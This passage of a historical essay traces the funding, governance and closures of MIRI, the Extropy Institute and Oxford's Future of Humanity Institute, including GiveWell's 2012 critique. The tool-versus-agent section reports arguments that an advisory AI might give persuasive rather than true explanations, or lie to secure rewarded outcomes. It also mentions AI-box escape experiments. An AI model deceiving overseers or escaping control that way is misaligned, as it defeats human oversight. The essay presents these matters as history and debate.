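The institute's tax returns first described building an AI as its whole purpose, then moved it to the end of a list and attached a condition. This change lagged behind what people at the institute believed. Yudkowsky had decided by about 2003 that a hastily built AI could be fatal, but the original wording stayed on the returns for another three years.

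The staff's work also changed with the leadership. In 2007 Ben Goertzel, who had mocked the Extropians in 2000, became director of research. The next year the institute gave a grant to help start OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI, and eleven interns worked on it that summer with money from Google. After Emerson left, the institute lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. Under Muehlhauser, the institute sold the summit to Singularity University, a company that runs courses on technology, and renamed itself MIRI. It then cut back publicity to concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

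MIRI changed direction again early in 2024. It announced that it would put policy, communications and technical governance research ahead of technical alignment research, which tries to make an AI pursue the goals people intend. Technical governance covers questions such as how governments could check compliance with an agreement to limit AI. MIRI's main objective is now to persuade the major powers to stop developing the most advanced AI systems.

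A commenter on MIRI's (2024) announcement wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about alignment could do such different work. MIRI partly addressed this by hiring other people. One recruit wrote on its blog that he had taught high school English for nineteen years. According to a summary of MIRI's (2024) year-end update, the organisation had reserves for about two more years at the end of 2024.

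MIRI's founders would not have expected the work it was doing in 2026. *Announcing* (2026) introduces AI StopWatch, MIRI's channel for news and analysis about AI, and reports that the technical governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Soares had spoken at a meeting of chief executives, and Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, had appeared on Fox News. MIRI also published a memo collecting the Chinese government's statements on AI governance, and was giving away a thousand electronic copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book arguing for a halt.

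MIRI has worked on one subject for 26 years, but it reversed its aim along the way. By the strict measure this is poor continuity, though keeping the original aim might have been worse. Its founders concluded that their first plan could have killed everyone, and if that is correct, they were right to drop it.

The loss of documents is harder to excuse. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new research private by default. Two years later it reported that the research it had begun in 2017 was going slowly and that it needed to change course. Anyone can read Yudkowsky's 2001 plan for building a Friendly AI, including its mistakes, but outsiders who want to avoid repeating MIRI's failures after 2017 have much less published material to learn from.

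### The Extropy Institute runs out of money

The Extropy Institute was a tax-exempt educational body that called itself a "networking ideas exchange". Its money came from memberships and conference fees, and it never tried to build anything.

The phrase comes from the Extropy Institute's website. More (1997) gave the institute's founding year as 1992 in *Extropy Institute*, but later accounts give 1990. Perhaps the founders started the group in 1990 and incorporated it later.

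The institute had difficulties well before it ended. In October 2000 some members complained that they were getting little for their dues. More (2000) replied in *ExI memberships* that the institute had not employed him for quite some time and that its funds were "extremely limited". He offered a free year to any dissatisfied member who had missed the 1999 conference. He also hoped the institute would come to depend less on him or on any small group.

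That era did not come. The institute held its last Extro conference in 2001 and an online summit in 2004. On 3 May 2006 its president, Natasha Vita-More (More's wife), told the members that the board had voted unanimously to close. In *ANNOUNCE*, Vita-More (2006) gave as the reason that the mission was "essentially completed". The board wanted to turn next to the Proactionary Principle, More's proposal for weighing what would be lost by banning a technology as well as the risks of allowing it. Her letter does not give the date of the legal dissolution.

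Other people close to the institute gave less cheerful reasons for the closure. A former board member, writing in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Special Report*, mentioned "little financial support" and being too far ahead of the times. *Chapter's End* (2006), a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, said the closure made official what had effectively happened a few years earlier, when the institute did not attempt an expansion like Foresight's. The blogger still agreed that the institute had met its original goals, since life extension had moved from small forums to the evening news.

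The two explanations are compatible. An institute set up to spread ideas can reasonably claim success once the ideas have spread. But More's message of 2000 shows that the money and the paid staff had gone years before anyone declared the mission complete, so lack of money is the better explanation of why the institute stopped working. More later conceded in the Roots of Progress newsletter that having no money was not the best way to start. He added that this was before Silicon Valley gave millions to the groups that grew out of the movement.

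Thiel's matching appeal had ended that February, and the first Singularity Summit opened ten days after the letter announcing the closure.

The Extropy Institute's papers have outlasted it. The board turned the website into a reference library, where the closing letter can still be read in *Next Steps*, and volunteers kept the mailing list running. *Extropy* magazine survives in old scans. In *A conversation with Max More*, Prisco suggests using AI to turn the scans into clean electronic editions, but someone would have to volunteer to do it.

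### Hanson's professorship and Bostrom's institute

Hanson has taught economics at George Mason University since 1999. A tenured professor doesn't need a donor who cares about superintelligence, and can return to an old idea when he likes. Hanson expanded his 1994 essay on uploads into a book, *The Age of Em*, which Oxford University Press published in 2016. His web pages on the university's server also include the 1998 debate and a 1995 Ottawa Citizen profile of the Extropians. But the university pays Hanson as an economist, and if he retires, it has no reason to replace him with somebody who studies uploads.

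Bostrom spent longer in temporary posts. His curriculum vitae shows that he was a lecturer at Yale from 2000 to 2002 and held a British Academy fellowship at Oxford from 2003 to 2005. It lists no journal article mainly about machine intelligence between his 1998 timing paper and 2003. He published on probability and selection effects instead, although his 2002 paper on human extinction discussed superintelligence as one danger among many.

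Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with three years of funding from James Martin, a wealthy writer on computing who funded a whole school of such institutes at Oxford. Sandberg joined him and Hanson became a research associate, so the institute brought together three of the thirteen commenters of 1998.

At first, the Future of Humanity Institute paid its researchers mostly to work on topics other than superintelligence. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that it had only three salaried researchers besides the director, and that they sometimes had to study less relevant topics "just to pay the bills". Their first major project, with European Union funding, was on the ethics of improving human abilities. AI became a main subject only after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival. The chapter on AI outgrew the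 rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller. The institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

After the book, the institute was no longer short of money. Open Philanthropy gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second gift was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. The institute grew to about forty staff. Because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anybody, the institute gave researchers two- or three-year contracts and renewed perhaps 30 per cent of them.

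### Why Oxford closed it

The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its appointments and its accounts. The faculty's rules made it nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines. Broderick had complained that no university has a chair for someone interested in everything, and this was still partly true even inside an institute designed for such people. By one administrator's count, it took 308 e-mails to get a single small grant into the institute's account, even though the funder and the university had already approved it. In 2021 the largest team, which studied AI governance, left the university to escape these restrictions.

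In 2020 the faculty stopped the Future of Humanity Institute from raising money or hiring. The institute could not replace researchers who left, and much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. By 2022 the staff could no longer update their own website. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its farewell statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds". In *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute (updated)*, Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, also attributed the closure to the faculty's decisions.

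Sandberg calls the process a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he partly blames the institute. He says it had not invested enough in university politics, had several times misjudged how colleagues would take its messages, and had kept its informal habits for too long as it grew. These admissions make his account more credible, but it is still only one side's, as he acknowledges, and the faculty has published nothing comparable.

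Some observers suspected another cause. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist e-mail he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s, and the university condemned its language. The controversy cannot explain the freeze, which had begun in 2020. Whether it influenced the decision on the contracts is unknown.

The university did help preserve the record. The Future of Humanity Institute (2024) deposited Sandberg's report in Oxford's research archive four days before closing, and many of its books and papers are in libraries. But a single page with a four-paragraph statement replaced the institute's website, as Ough describes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. When Sandberg traced how the institute's stated goals had changed, he had to cite Internet Archive copies of its old pages.

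The Future of Humanity Institute's goals were steadier than MIRI's. In 2005 it aimed to understand humanity's long-term prospects, and in 2020 it was still working on "big picture questions for human civilisation". A purpose this broad is easy to keep because almost any new research topic fits it.

After nineteen years inside a university, Bostrom left Oxford and founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, an independent body where he is principal researcher. Yudkowsky had used the same kind of arrangement since 2000. Sandberg moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm.

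### Writers with no institution behind them

Several members of the 1998 panel stopped writing about superintelligence, for reasons that had little in common.

Alexander Chislenko died in May 2000. Friends kept his essays on the web, but nobody had the job of developing his argument that forecasters focus on whichever quantity is about to peak. An institute might have assigned that job to a colleague.

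Michael Nielsen had other work to do. In 2000 he and Isaac Chuang published what became the standard textbook on quantum computing, and he later campaigned for scientists to share their work openly. He came back to superintelligence in 2023 with a long set of notes on whether it might destroy humanity. By then the question had become respectable and urgent, and he didn't need an institute to bring him back to it.

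Damien Sullivan seems to have published nothing more on superintelligence. He never explained why, but he had already tired of the topic in 1998, so boredom is the most likely reason.

More's interest was interrupted by his job running the Alcor Life Extension Foundation, which freezes people after death in the hope of reviving them. He held the job from 2011 to 2020, according to Munk Debates' *Max More*. In 2025 he began a series on the singularity in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with one instalment headed "Putting Brakes on the Singularity". He had already been sceptical of a sudden takeoff in 1998.

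Others carried on without any institution. Peter McCluskey became an investor and still reviews books about AI on his blog. Mitchell Porter has been commenting on LessWrong since its early years. Lacking an institutional job evidently doesn't make people lose interest, but it limits them to what one person can write in spare hours, and no one continues the work when they stop.

### The institute or its founder?

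Yudkowsky had been writing about superintelligence for nearly four years before the Singularity Institute existed. Until about 2005 the institute was mainly a way of paying him, and the Atkinses could have done much the same by sending him a monthly cheque. His persistence therefore explains how the work survived its first few years better than the institute does.

A monthly cheque to one person is a weaker explanation of what came later. It would not have paid for the workshops that brought in Soares, and Thiel might not have offered to match gifts to a private individual. The institute also kept going while its founder worked on other things. He wrote mostly about rationality from 2006 to 2009, and in the 2011 plan his return to Friendly AI research was still in the future. De Blanc's 2009 paper and a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman appeared in the meantime.

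But much of the institute's apparent success came through Yudkowsky's writing. His essays started LessWrong, which supplied the recruits. According to Timelines, several of the larger donors first came across the institute through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan fiction he published in instalments from 2010 to 2015. Even the essays owed something to a university, since he wrote many of them for Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson and the Oxford institute started together in 2006.

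The Extropy Institute faded after More stopped working for it, which suggests that such bodies last only as long as their founders' attention. Bostrom directed his institute for all nineteen years, and it had plenty of money at the end, but it closed anyway because a faculty could close it. The Singularity Institute was a separate corporation with its own board, so nobody outside it had that power. Three cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that even a persistent founder needs both donors and legal independence to keep an institute going.

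Some people also stayed in the debate after their organisations had closed. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports that More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI online in January 2026. Of their institutes, only Yudkowsky's still existed. He argued for a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it, while More stressed how many people will die of ageing if nobody builds advanced AI.

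Better records could show more clearly whether MIRI or its founder, Yudkowsky, did more to keep the work going. Yudkowsky mattered more if most of the institute's staff and donors first came because of something he had written, rather than through a workshop, an internship or another member of staff. A count of publications by author and year would show how much research continued whenever he turned to something else.

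One episode suggests that an institute's work can still depend on particular people. In July 2016 MIRI announced a new programme of research on machine learning. A year later it set most of the programme aside, even though it had money and an executive director, because two of the researchers had left and a third was on leave. MIRI has never had to work without Yudkowsky for long. He announced a sabbatical in February 2023, and MIRI set up its new policy and communications teams over the following two years, but by 2025 he was back in public promoting the book he had written with Soares.

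## To whom was the Singularity Institute answerable?

Nobody outside the Singularity Institute could close it the way Oxford's philosophy faculty closed Bostrom's institute. This helped it survive, but it also meant few people could make it explain itself. The institute spent donors' money, made claims about machines that didn't exist, and meant to build one that would affect everyone alive. The law gave the donors' money some protection, but it gave outsiders almost none against a mistaken claim or a dangerous machine.

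### What a small charity had to do

Georgia law required the institute's directors to act in good faith and with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. To be tax-exempt under federal law, the institute had to pursue a charitable, educational or scientific purpose. It could pay its officers reasonably for their work but could not otherwise let insiders profit. The exemption also limited its lobbying and barred it from supporting candidates for office.

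The institute also needed more than one source of money. A public charity normally has to get about a third of its support from the general public or from government, and only a small part of any large donor's gifts counts towards this. A charity that fails the test becomes a private foundation, which is subject to stricter rules. The Atkinses could not have paid for everything indefinitely without the institute losing its public charity status.

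Every year the institute had to file a tax return that anyone could ask to see. A charity can now use a shorter form if it has less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page in its database of tax returns. With less than $50,000 in revenue, a charity need only confirm that it still exists. The limits were lower in 2000, when the institute filed the short form for its first five months.

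The tax authorities and the state's attorney general could act if the directors broke the rules. Donors generally had no right to sue over how the institute spent their gifts, so their main power was to stop giving.

That left the board to supervise the institute from day to day. The three founders most likely made up the whole board at first. Two of them supplied money for the third's research, so such a board would have had no independent members. Later boards were larger but still close to the institute. In 2014 the five directors included a former president of the institute, a donor who had matched other people's gifts, and Yudkowsky, the only director who drew a salary.

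By 2024 Yudkowsky was chair of the board and MIRI's highest-paid employee. His pay had risen from $188,233 in 2022 to $599,970 in 2024. The figures alone don't show anything improper, since MIRI had paid another employee almost as much in 2021, and directors normally take no part in setting their own pay. But a donor who objected would have had little leverage, because MIRI was funded mainly by money it had received earlier. Contributions in 2024 covered only 9 per cent of its spending.

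### The theft of 2009

In November 2009 an intern who had arrived two months earlier discovered that somebody had been stealing from the institute. The loss was $118,803, or 22 per cent of that year's budget of $541,080. ProPublica's figures imply that the institute began 2010 with about $170,000, so the stolen money was equal to more than two-thirds of what it had left.

The institute attributed the loss to "a contractor" on its Form 990 for 2009, in a passage that Timelines quotes. But in July 2012 Muehlhauser, by then executive director, wrote that two former employees had stolen the money.

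The difference between a contractor and an employee may only be wording. The institute's 2010 return shows pay for executives but no other salaries, which suggests that it treated its other workers as contractors for tax purposes. A colleague could easily have called them employees. The number of thieves is harder to reconcile. Muehlhauser is probably right that there were two, because he wrote after the institute had won court judgments against both. The institute may have identified only one when it filed the form.

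The two people had agreed to the judgments, which required repayment in full. By July 2012 the institute had recovered only several thousand dollars.

Muehlhauser blamed the theft on poor monitoring of the institute's funds. The institute hired the intern as its chief compliance officer in December 2009. It also consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people began checking them regularly. A LessWrong reader suggested also requiring two people to approve any large payment, which can prevent a theft that regular checks would catch only after the money had left.

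The public returns were useful, but they could not have exposed the theft. Reinhart, the unconnected donor who examined them in *SIAI*, found that the opening balance for 2006 was $70,179 too low. He traced the discrepancy to expenses the institute had apparently left out of one part of the form, and concluded that no money was missing. He knew about the theft only because the institute had reported it. The institute had moved in 2005 to California, which requires an independent audit only of charities with revenue of at least $2 million, several times what the institute received.

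### GiveWell's questions

No editor, head of department or grant committee had to approve the institute's claims before it published them. Subscribers to the Extropians list had found gaps in Yudkowsky's arguments, but he could ignore them without consequence. Holden Karnofsky's criticism was harder to ignore because it could affect donations. He had co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends a few to donors, and people kept asking GiveWell about the Singularity Institute.

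Karnofsky wrote in a GiveWell (2010) blog post that he didn't consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors to do good. He intended to learn more and planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit. Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the institute's staff the following February. They told him about a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of the research on subjects such as diet, which had no obvious connection with AI. He then argued with Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder and donor to the institute, in an exchange that GiveWell (2011) released.

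Karnofsky (2012) posted his full review, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, on LessWrong on 11 May 2012, explaining that GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He had shown Muehlhauser a draft, and he promised to read up to 50,000 words of reply if the institute officially approved them.

Muehlhauser's first answer appeared at the top of the review, where he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this admission in the institute's favour.

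### Could anyone trust a Friendly AI?

Karnofsky thought that if the institute designed a Friendly AI and switched it on, the chance of disaster would exceed 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that the AI was safe.

Karnofsky saw several ways for the design to fail. The programmers might have captured their values incorrectly in the mathematics, or captured them perfectly but overlooked something terrible about them. Or the AI's picture of the world might contain a flaw that appeared only after it had made large changes. His underlying point was that complicated plans usually fail when people can't test them and learn from the results. He admitted that he had no tight argument for his figure.

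Muehlhauser, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and named other dangers. For example, an AI's values might change for the worse when it revised its basic concepts, or its makers might prefer an AI that put them in charge of the universe. But he argued that not trying was worse, because somebody would then almost certainly build an unfriendly AI.

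This answer works only if there is no safer kind of machine to build instead. Muehlhauser recognised this and wrote that the objection depended on Karnofsky's next one.

### Tools and agents

Karnofsky's alternative was a program like Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent, which acts on its own conclusions.

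Tools and agents both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim. A tool then displays that action with an explanation, while an agent carries it out. If programmers can write the calculation as a separate step, they can leave out the instructions for acting. Karnofsky thought this was possible in most or all modern software and should be the default expectation for advanced AI.

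He distinguished this from locking up a dangerous AI and asking it questions, as in Yudkowsky's box experiments. A tool would have no wishes, including a wish to escape. He even thought a sufficiently intelligent tool might help people solve the problem of Friendly AI, which would make the institute's earlier theories unnecessary. It bothered him that the institute had published almost nothing on the idea and seemed to assume that any advanced AI would be an agent.

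Yudkowsky answered this objection in a separate article. He pointed out that a program can't compare every possible plan for a hard problem. Even for a Rubik's cube, researchers took many years to write a program that could solve any position in at most 20 moves. A planner that outdid humans at such problems would have to do original computer science and write new code, which is far more than a route finder does. The planner's designers would have to understand what was happening inside it.

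The program would also have to explain its plans. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, biologists might be unable to check whether the protein would fold as predicted, and would have to trust the answer. If the designers told the program to make its explanations convincing, it might choose explanations that were persuasive rather than true. If they rewarded it for good outcomes, it might lie to bring them about. Yudkowsky concluded that somebody would still have to translate the English instruction to suggest plans without acting on them into safe mathematics.

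Eliezer Yudkowsky denied that the institute had been negligent in overlooking "tool AI", software that advises people instead of acting on its own. He argued that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and I. J. Good had all thought about advanced AI without settling on tool AI as the obvious answer, and that the leading AI textbook discussed Friendly AI and the risks of AI for three and a half pages without mentioning it. Much existing software, he added, already acts without asking anyone, including programs that adjust a car's fuel mix or trade shares in microseconds.

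Yudkowsky made a good case that a powerful tool would be hard to design safely, but this doesn't make it as dangerous as an agent. A person who receives a bad plan from a tool may still notice the fault and refuse to follow it. Yudkowsky conceded in his article that Karnofsky's suggestion might be right, and a comment under Karnofsky's review, evidently by Yudkowsky, did not completely deny that tools might be safer.

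A system administrator raised a more practical difficulty in the same discussion. When he wrote a program that reliably gave good answers, he routinely gave it the power to act on them so that it would no longer interrupt him. AI companies did something similar in the 2020s. They first sold language models that answered questions, as Karnofsky's default would suggest. But customers had good reasons to want agents, and the companies then connected the models to other software and let them carry out tasks.

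### How many assumptions?

Karnofsky also objected that the institute's forecast required too many things to go a particular way. Specialised programs might change the world so much before general AI arrived that theories from 2012 would no longer apply. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone was using the internet.

Programmers might also find that they couldn't separate making an AI intelligent from making it helpful. As far as Karnofsky knew, the makers of Apple's Siri could judge its intelligence only by how well it helped people. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

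Muehlhauser replied that the case for worrying about AI required fewer assumptions to all be true than many people thought. He preferred to forecast outcomes that could come about in several ways.

Some invented figures show why the disagreement matters. If a disaster requires five independent events, each with a 70 per cent chance, its probability is 17 per cent. But if any one of three independent routes would cause it, each with a 30 per cent chance, its probability is 66 per cent. Karnofsky described the institute's forecast as a chain of events and Muehlhauser described a set of alternative routes, but neither had good evidence for the probabilities.

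Karnofsky's 90 per cent has not held up well. Developers did make language models more helpful and more capable at the same time, as he suggested they might, but researchers still distinguish between what a model can do and what it tries to do. But those researchers mostly study trained neural networks, and little of their work starts from the designs the institute was considering in 2012.

### The institute's record

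Karnofsky also doubted that the institute was competent enough to deserve money even from people who accepted its arguments. A LessWrong reader reposted this part of his review as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique*.

Karnofsky thought that an institute with such important claims should have persuaded more impressive people. Supporters had mentioned Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no statement in which either endorsed the institute's specific views. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from openness and strong institutions. Both might have supported the institute because they liked its conferences.

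The institute had some better evidence of outside interest. In 2011 Tallinn told Karnofsky that Moshe Looks, an AI developer at Google, had publicly advised others in the field to listen to Yudkowsky. In his reply, Muehlhauser mentioned the philosopher David Chalmers, who had come into contact with the institute through its summit and written two papers on the singularity. These examples show that some specialists took the subject seriously, but not that they thought the institute could solve the problem.

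Karnofsky's criticism of the institute's attitude to feedback was harder to answer. The institute had recently published a strategic plan and begun monthly progress reports, but its goals were either basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as more papers. He wanted it to attempt something that outsiders could judge, such as a commercially useful invention. He also thought it tended to blame disagreement on other people's poor reasoning and listen mainly to people who already shared its views. Its staff published little and seemed to spend much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training.

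In a comment under the review, Muehlhauser described telephoning the institute's advisers after he became executive director. Most were pleased to hear from him, because nobody at the institute had ever asked for their advice.

He had no management experience when he took the job. He read what experts recommended, consulted people who had solved the same problem, and followed their advice. Readers noticed that many of his improvements came from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*, and one pointed out that several had cost very little, which made it hard to blame the earlier failures entirely on a shortage of money.

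In another comment, the writer, evidently Yudkowsky, admitted that he had lacked the ability to run the institute and had known it. The people he hoped would run it had not succeeded either, but donors kept it going long enough for it to find Muehlhauser. This was lucky for the institute, but it also shows how weak the donors' control had been, since they had kept funding the institute for more than ten years while it neglected ordinary good practice.

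One reason may be that many supporters told Karnofsky the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He rejected this argument as a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. If a big enough promise can outweigh any doubt, the stranger can always get the wallet by promising more. Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, the institute's former president, rejected the supporters' argument too.

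Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the supporters he had met relied mainly on this reasoning. A donor who thinks this way has little reason to ask whether the institute's arguments are good or its staff are capable, because almost any answer leaves some chance of success.

Karnofsky advised people who cared about humanity's survival to put their money in a fund for later use. He thought that withholding it would do more for the institute's mission than donating it, because the institute would then have a reason to improve. Muehlhauser partly agreed. He wrote that the institute should probably close if somebody started a more effective and equally flexible group, but he thought reforming the institute would be easier.

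### The critic's organisation becomes a funder

Karnofsky was still questioning MIRI's leaders in October 2013, when he asked them who was doing what (Open Philanthropy, 2013). Yudkowsky said his next job was to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, and that he might put the first draft on Facebook.

Karnofsky helped to lead Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and had granted MIRI more than $14 million by 2022. The early grants came with severe criticism, so they were not a complete reversal.

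Before making its first grant to MIRI, in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked its technical advisers and several outside academics to review MIRI's papers. It concluded that the research was unlikely to do much to reduce the risks from AI, and compared the papers to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It still gave $500,000, partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the subject early and had helped others enter the field.

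The next year Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's paper on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. This was the kind of check Karnofsky had wanted in 2012, in which a respected specialist outside MIRI judged a specific piece of work. But one reviewer's opinion of one paper could not establish that the wider research programme would make AI safer.

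Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI, $7.7 million over two years, in 2020. By then MIRI was keeping most of its new research private, so academics could no longer judge it in the same way. A committee of people from the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, set the amount.

### A plan that didn't need permission

Even honest accounting and strict peer review could not have given the public a say in whether the institute built a seed AI. Yudkowsky did not seek the public's agreement in "The Plan to Singularity", which he wrote before the institute existed. He wanted rich backers in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in seed AI, and "no interference from politicians". He also wanted the companies that rented out supercomputers to either believe in the project or "turn a blind eye" when the time came to run the finished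 program.

He expected opposition, some of it on moral grounds and some from people whose reactions came from *Star Trek*. He thought supporters should resist attempts to regulate AI, evade any rules that passed, and keep copies of their work in several countries so that they could move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a government banned AI completely, he thought they might have to go underground, with anonymous programmers exchanging encrypted code.

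Yudkowsky expected the United States to adopt measures milder than a complete ban, such as restrictions on public funding or disclosure requirements. He had dropped an earlier idea of running the AI across the internet, mainly because it would have exposed the project to protest and regulation.

He believed he was acting in everyone's interest, and he hoped to share the benefits of the singularity with as many people as possible. He also considered whether it was right to leave ordinary people out. He answered that they would hear about the singularity sooner or later anyway, so the ethical question was "somewhat moot". But hearing about the project would not give them a say in it, and his plans for evading regulation were meant to keep it going even if a legislature had voted against it.

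In a September 2000 notice, Yudkowsky marked large parts of the Plan obsolete but did not withdraw the advice on regulation. The new plan called for a small private team, which would have given outsiders even less chance to see what was happening.

Charity law did not make the institute answerable for safety either. The tax authorities had to decide whether building a self-improving AI qualified for exemption, not whether the AI would be safe. In practice, the public was protected because the institute never came close to building one.

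MIRI now wants the kind of government control that Yudkowsky once planned to escape. In a March 2023 article in *Time*, which Timelines quotes, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce the most powerful AI systems, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He also wanted immediate international agreements to stop the work from moving to another country. In the Plan, he had recommended such a move to escape government control.

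Karnofsky had similarly argued in 2012 that a programmer greedy enough to release an unsafe agent would be unlikely to bother with Friendly AI theory, so security measures that stopped people from releasing such an agent would be more useful. He didn't propose a worldwide halt, but MIRI's later emphasis on controlling developers is closer to his position than to the institute's at the time.

The reversal makes MIRI more answerable to the public in one important respect. A private team might have built a seed AI without asking anybody, but only governments can impose a worldwide halt. People who oppose a halt can argue against MIRI in public and, in democracies, vote against politicians who agree with it. MIRI's technical governance team also takes part in ordinary policymaking. In 2024 it answered requests for comment from the United Nations and two US government bodies.

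### What universities and companies would have checked

A university or company would have supervised the institute's work more closely in some respects, but might not have asked whether the institute should build a superintelligence.

| What needs checking | At a university | At a company |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Finance office, auditors, conditions on grants | Directors and investors; compulsory audits for companies listed on a stock exchange |
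| Claims | Referees, grant committees, appointment panels | Investors before they pay, customers once there is a product |
| Effects on outsiders | Ethics committees for research on people; safety committees for some biology | Liability for harm; licences in regulated industries such as medicine |

The Singularity Institute's controls were unusually weak, since it lost more than a fifth of a year's budget to theft, which would threaten most organisations. Larger institutions don't prevent every theft either. Between 2013 and 2021 an administrator at Yale's medical school stole about $40 million by ordering electronic equipment and having it sold. This was hundreds of times the institute's loss, but a tiny part of Yale's spending. Auditors can fail too, as investors in the energy company Enron discovered in 2001.

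Universities had a clearer advantage in checking claims, because a young researcher who wants a permanent post must eventually convince specialists who don't already agree with him. Yudkowsky never had to do this, and Karnofsky's review came twelve years after the institute's founding. University checks are still limited, since referees miss many errors and a professor can publish a popular book without consulting them.

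Investors would have asked the institute different questions. Webmind, a company Goertzel helped found in the 1990s to build a thinking machine, closed in 2001 after its money ran out. Its investors had expected a profit, so they had more reason than a charity's donors to stop paying when none appeared, but no particular reason to ask whether the machine could be dangerous if it succeeded.

In biology, universities did have a system for considering dangers to outsiders. From 1976, American researchers with federal health grants had to follow safety rules for experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and local committees checked their plans. AI had no comparable system in 2000. A university ethics committee might well have wanted to review Yudkowsky's box experiments, because they involved human volunteers, but a professor would not have needed its approval to write a self-improving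 AI on an office computer.
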